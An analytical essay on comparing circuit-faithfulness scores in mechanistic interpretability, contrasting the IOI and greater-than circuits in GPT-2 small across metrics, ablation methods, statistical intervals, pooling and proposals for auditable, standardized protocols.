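*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, treats the IOI circuit as a set of 1,041 edges. Miller and colleagues classify its ablation method as the same as the greater-than study's, except that it ablates edges instead of paths. The circuit's logit difference was 3.24, which is 79% of the full model's 4.11. In the original IOI study, the full model's logit difference was 3.56, so the two studies must have used different prompts or run the model differently. Dividing 3.24 by 3.56 would give 91%, but that ratio combines scores from two experiments and doesn't describe the result of either.

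*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports a probability difference of 76.8% for the greater-than circuit, compared with 72.7% when most MLPs are ablated. The 76.8% figure is 94% of the original 81.7% for the full model. It comes from a test closer to the one for IOI, which also left the MLPs running. The paper states that its results are not directly comparable with the original ones because of the MLPs. It also lists eight heads for the circuit, while Hanna and colleagues name seven.

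Hanna and colleagues traced the circuit back to earlier layers, which added four MLPs and three heads. The extended circuit's probability difference was 71.5%, or 88% of the full model's.

| Comparison | IOI | Greater-than | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 87% | 89% | 2 |
| Greater-than circuit extended to earlier layers | 87% | 88% | 0.4 |
| Heads mean-ablated, MLPs left running | 87% | 94% | 7 |
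| Corrupted activations outside the circuit | 79% | 89% | 10 |

The greater-than circuit scores higher in every row, but the gap ranges from almost zero to 10 points. These comparisons leave out Miller and colleagues' edge test, in which the IOI circuit scored about 150%. That test also distinguished between token positions, which may explain part of the difference from 79%.

The choice of baseline could also change the gap. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) subtracts the model's performance on corrupted inputs from both the circuit's score and the full model's, which neither original paper does. If that baseline were −36.6% for greater-than, the circuit would recover (72.7 + 36.6) / (81.7 + 36.6) = 92%. If it were zero for IOI, the IOI circuit would stay at 87%. The 2025 paper's own scores can't be used to complete the record for IOI, because its IOI experiments first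 fine-tuned GPT-2 on the task, so the scores are for a different model.

### Matching the metrics

All the comparisons in the table still set a logit difference against a probability difference. A rough conversion shows how much this matters. If a model chooses between only two outcomes with a logit difference of d, the probability difference is

(eᵈ − 1) / (eᵈ + 1)

For IOI, the full model's logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to a probability difference of 0.945, and the circuit's 3.10 corresponds to 0.914. The circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference but 97% of the probability difference. Probabilities flatten out near 1, so a circuit can lose much of the logit difference while the probabilities hardly change.

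The same formula can be inverted to convert the probability differences for greater-than into logit differences, treating "a later year" and "not a later year" as the two outcomes. The model's 0.817 becomes a logit difference of 2.30 and the circuit's 0.727 becomes 1.84, so the circuit recovers 80% of the model's logit difference.

| Circuit and test | Logit scale | Probability scale |
|---|---|---|
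| IOI, original test | 87% | 97% |
| IOI, edge test from the ACDC paper | 79% | 96% |
| Greater-than, original test | 80% | 89% |

With the original tests, the greater-than circuit scores 2 points higher than the IOI circuit when each keeps its own metric, but the IOI circuit scores 7 or 8 points higher when both use the same metric. With the more closely matched ablations, the two circuits score about the same on the logit scale, and the IOI circuit scores higher on the probability scale.

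The conversions are approximate because they apply the formula to averages instead of to each prompt, and they ignore words other than the two names. A proper reanalysis would calculate both metrics from the outputs for each prompt. But the conversions show that the published order can't be trusted, because a reasonable change of metric reverses it.

### An interval for the difference

Even if the two scores measured the same quantity, whether a 2-point gap was meaningful would depend on which prompts the claim covers.

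The gap could be real for the sentences in the original studies. The full model's probability difference had a standard deviation of 19.3 points across the 10,000 greater-than sentences, so the standard error of its mean is 0.2 points. If the circuit's scores vary about as much, the standard error of the recovery is at most about 0.3 points. If the IOI score is equally precise, the margin of error on the difference between the two results is about 0.9 points, and the interval excludes zero.

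For other wordings of the same tasks, the gap is far too small. Hanna and colleagues tried the greater-than circuit on three more kinds of prompt:

- "started in the year ... and ended in the year", where the circuit recovered 98.8%
- price ranges for luxury goods, where it recovered 88.9%
- lists of rising years, where it recovered 67.8%

Together with the original 89%, these scores have a standard deviation of about 13 points. If IOI templates vary as much, the standard error from wording is 13 points for greater-than, which has one template, and 13 / √15 = 3.4 points for IOI. The margin on the difference is then about 26 points. It should be wider, because four wordings are too few to estimate the standard deviation well.

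Hanna and colleagues chose the extra prompts to be increasingly different from the original, so the prompts were also not a random sample of wordings. On the lists of years, the model relied on another MLP and two more heads, and adding them raised recovery to 90.3%.

### The comparison that survives

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put both circuits through the same three tests:

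- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it.

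Both circuits fail all three tests, while two circuits compiled with Tracr pass all three. (The key to the results table mistakenly describes a pass as a rejected null hypothesis, but the text is clear about which circuits pass.) Shi and colleagues add that the trained-model circuits they tested are still far from random subnetworks.

The problem with metrics affects the equivalence result less, because the test uses only whether the circuit or the model scored higher on each prompt. Converting a two-way logit difference into a probability difference never changes that order. However, a pass or a fail gives little information about the size of the gap. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on nearly every prompt fails as clearly as one that scores far below it.

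Each circuit preserves most of GPT-2 small's average performance in its own paper's tests, but neither meets a strict standard of equivalence to the model. The evidence doesn't show that either circuit is more faithful than the other.

### When to pool results

Sometimes a reader wants to combine results instead of ranking them. The usual tool is a random-effects model, which treats each result as a common mean plus a study effect plus sampling error:

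yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

The result of study i is yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ, where μ is the common mean, uᵢ is the study effect with standard deviation τ, and eᵢ is the sampling error with standard deviation sᵢ. The estimate of μ is the average of the study results, weighted by 1 / (τ² + sᵢ²).

Suppose three teams measure the same circuit with the same metric and ablation, each on its own sample of templates. They get 80%, 85% and 90%, and each result has a sampling error of 2 points. The variance of the results is 25, and sampling error accounts for 4 of it, so the variance between studies, τ², is about 21 and τ is about 4.6 points. The mean is 85%, with a standard error of √(25/3) = 2.9 points. Ignoring the variance between studies would give a standard error of 1.2 points, which is too small.

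In this example, μ has a clear meaning. It is the average score the circuit would get if many more teams repeated the measurement with their own templates. Pooling is reasonable when:

- the studies estimate the same quantity, or someone can convert their results to it
- the remaining differences between them, such as the choice of templates, are ones the reader wants to average over
- the studies are independent, or the analysis accounts for any prompts or trained models they share
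- there are enough studies to estimate τ, which two studies can't do with any useful precision

When studies estimate different quantities, the mean of their results doesn't describe anything in the model. The IOI circuit's published scores include 79%, 87% and about 150%. With equal weights, their average is 105%, which looks like a nearly perfect match with the full model, although none of the three tests found one. If three more teams repeated the test that gave 87% and got the same score, the average would fall to 96% even though the circuit hadn't changed.

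Reporting a large τ doesn't solve this. In the example with three teams, τ describes how much scores vary between samples of templates. For the three IOI scores, it would describe how much scores vary between researchers' methods, which are not a random sample from any well-defined population. Listing the three scores with their methods is more informative.

### The quantity a claim asks for

Two papers can also base the same claim on different quantities. In their position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues distinguish the estimand a claim requires from the one its method identifies. They classify both using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether an activation predicts a refusal. The next covers the effects of interventions, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model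 refuses. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if the activation had been different.

A patching experiment, for example, identifies the average effect of one intervention on a set of prompts. Calling the patched components "the mechanism" seems to imply that the model needs them and that no others would suffice. Joshi and colleagues argue that the experiment shows neither, because another set of components might work equally well.

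Several explanations may fit the evidence equally well, even when it comes from the right rung. Joshi and colleagues call these explanations an equivalence class, and say that a method identifies an estimand only if the estimand has the same value for every explanation in the class.

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers gave each claim two rungs, one for the method and one for the wording. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than the method, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 63% from resampling whole papers. The average rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery (64%) and lowest in applied work (35%).

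These figures depend heavily on how one reads ordinary words. The coding rules put "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" on the top rung, though many researchers use "the circuit" to mean the one they found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

A language model made the original annotations, and seven models repeated the classification. Their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the models may share the same biases. Joshi and colleagues say the study measures how readers could misunderstand claims and doesn't show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

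The distinction helps with step 1 of the procedure, in which the reader records the quantity that each experiment identified, whatever the abstract calls it. For example, "we found the circuit for IOI" and "we found the circuit for greater-than" refer to different quantities despite their similar wording.

### Conflicting papers and a proposal for audits

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes an apparent contradiction caused by mismatched methods. In two peer-reviewed papers, Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024) proposed competing explanations of how small neural networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations. According to Lan and colleagues, Wu et al. (2025) brought both explanations under one framework and found that each was partly right, but that the two could not be compared because of their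 methods.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of published papers at any time, so that such conflicts come to light sooner. Practices that prove useful there would become written guidelines for auditors. They also propose a system that would trace each claim to the experiments, assumptions and earlier claims it depends on. As a precedent, they cite MIAME, a biology standard that sets the minimum researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once.

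The proposal is only a plan, and Lan and colleagues say nobody should rely on an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Recording the methods would have shown that the two group papers measured different things, but it took a new study to work out how their explanations fit together.

### One standard protocol or several

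Much of this work would be unnecessary if every paper used the same protocol. Benchmarks such as MIB already do this for circuit-discovery methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, runs six of these methods on IOI in GPT-2 small with the same settings, using 256 prompts to find each circuit and 256 to evaluate it. Readers can then be more confident that a difference in scores comes from the methods.

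Fixing the protocol in advance also makes claims easier to refute, because a team that can choose its ablation after seeing the results can make almost any circuit look faithful. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability can be used to evaluate models only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

The main objection to a standard is that it fixes a choice without justifying it. Miller and colleagues decline to prescribe one correct ablation because the best circuit for a task depends partly on the ablation. If everyone used mean ablation, scores would agree more closely, but that would not show whether mean ablation suits the question.

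Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should mean how much worse the model does, at best, without any information from it. This leads to optimal ablation, which replaces a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage. They prove that no other replacement chosen independently of the input does less damage on average. For the typical head or MLP on IOI, the damage was 33% of that from mean ablation and 11% of that from zero ablation. They attribute the extra damage from the other methods to misleading signals in the replacement activations.

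The proof determines the choice only for someone who accepts that definition of importance. A researcher who wants to know what happens when a component carries information from a different prompt still needs resampling.

A better answer to the objection is that researchers can report results from a shared protocol alongside those from their own. Hanna and colleagues could have kept the test that suits their claim and added one score on a common scale, and Wang and colleagues could have done the same for IOI. If two circuits rank in the same order on the shared test as on their own tests, readers have more reason to trust the ranking, and if they don't, readers learn that the ranking depends on the test. This approach also fits Lan and colleagues' view that guidelines should set minimum requirements and leave researchers free to do more.

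The shared score needs an error bar too. *CircuitKIT*'s comparison on IOI uses a single seed, so it can't show how much the scores would change with another sample of prompts.
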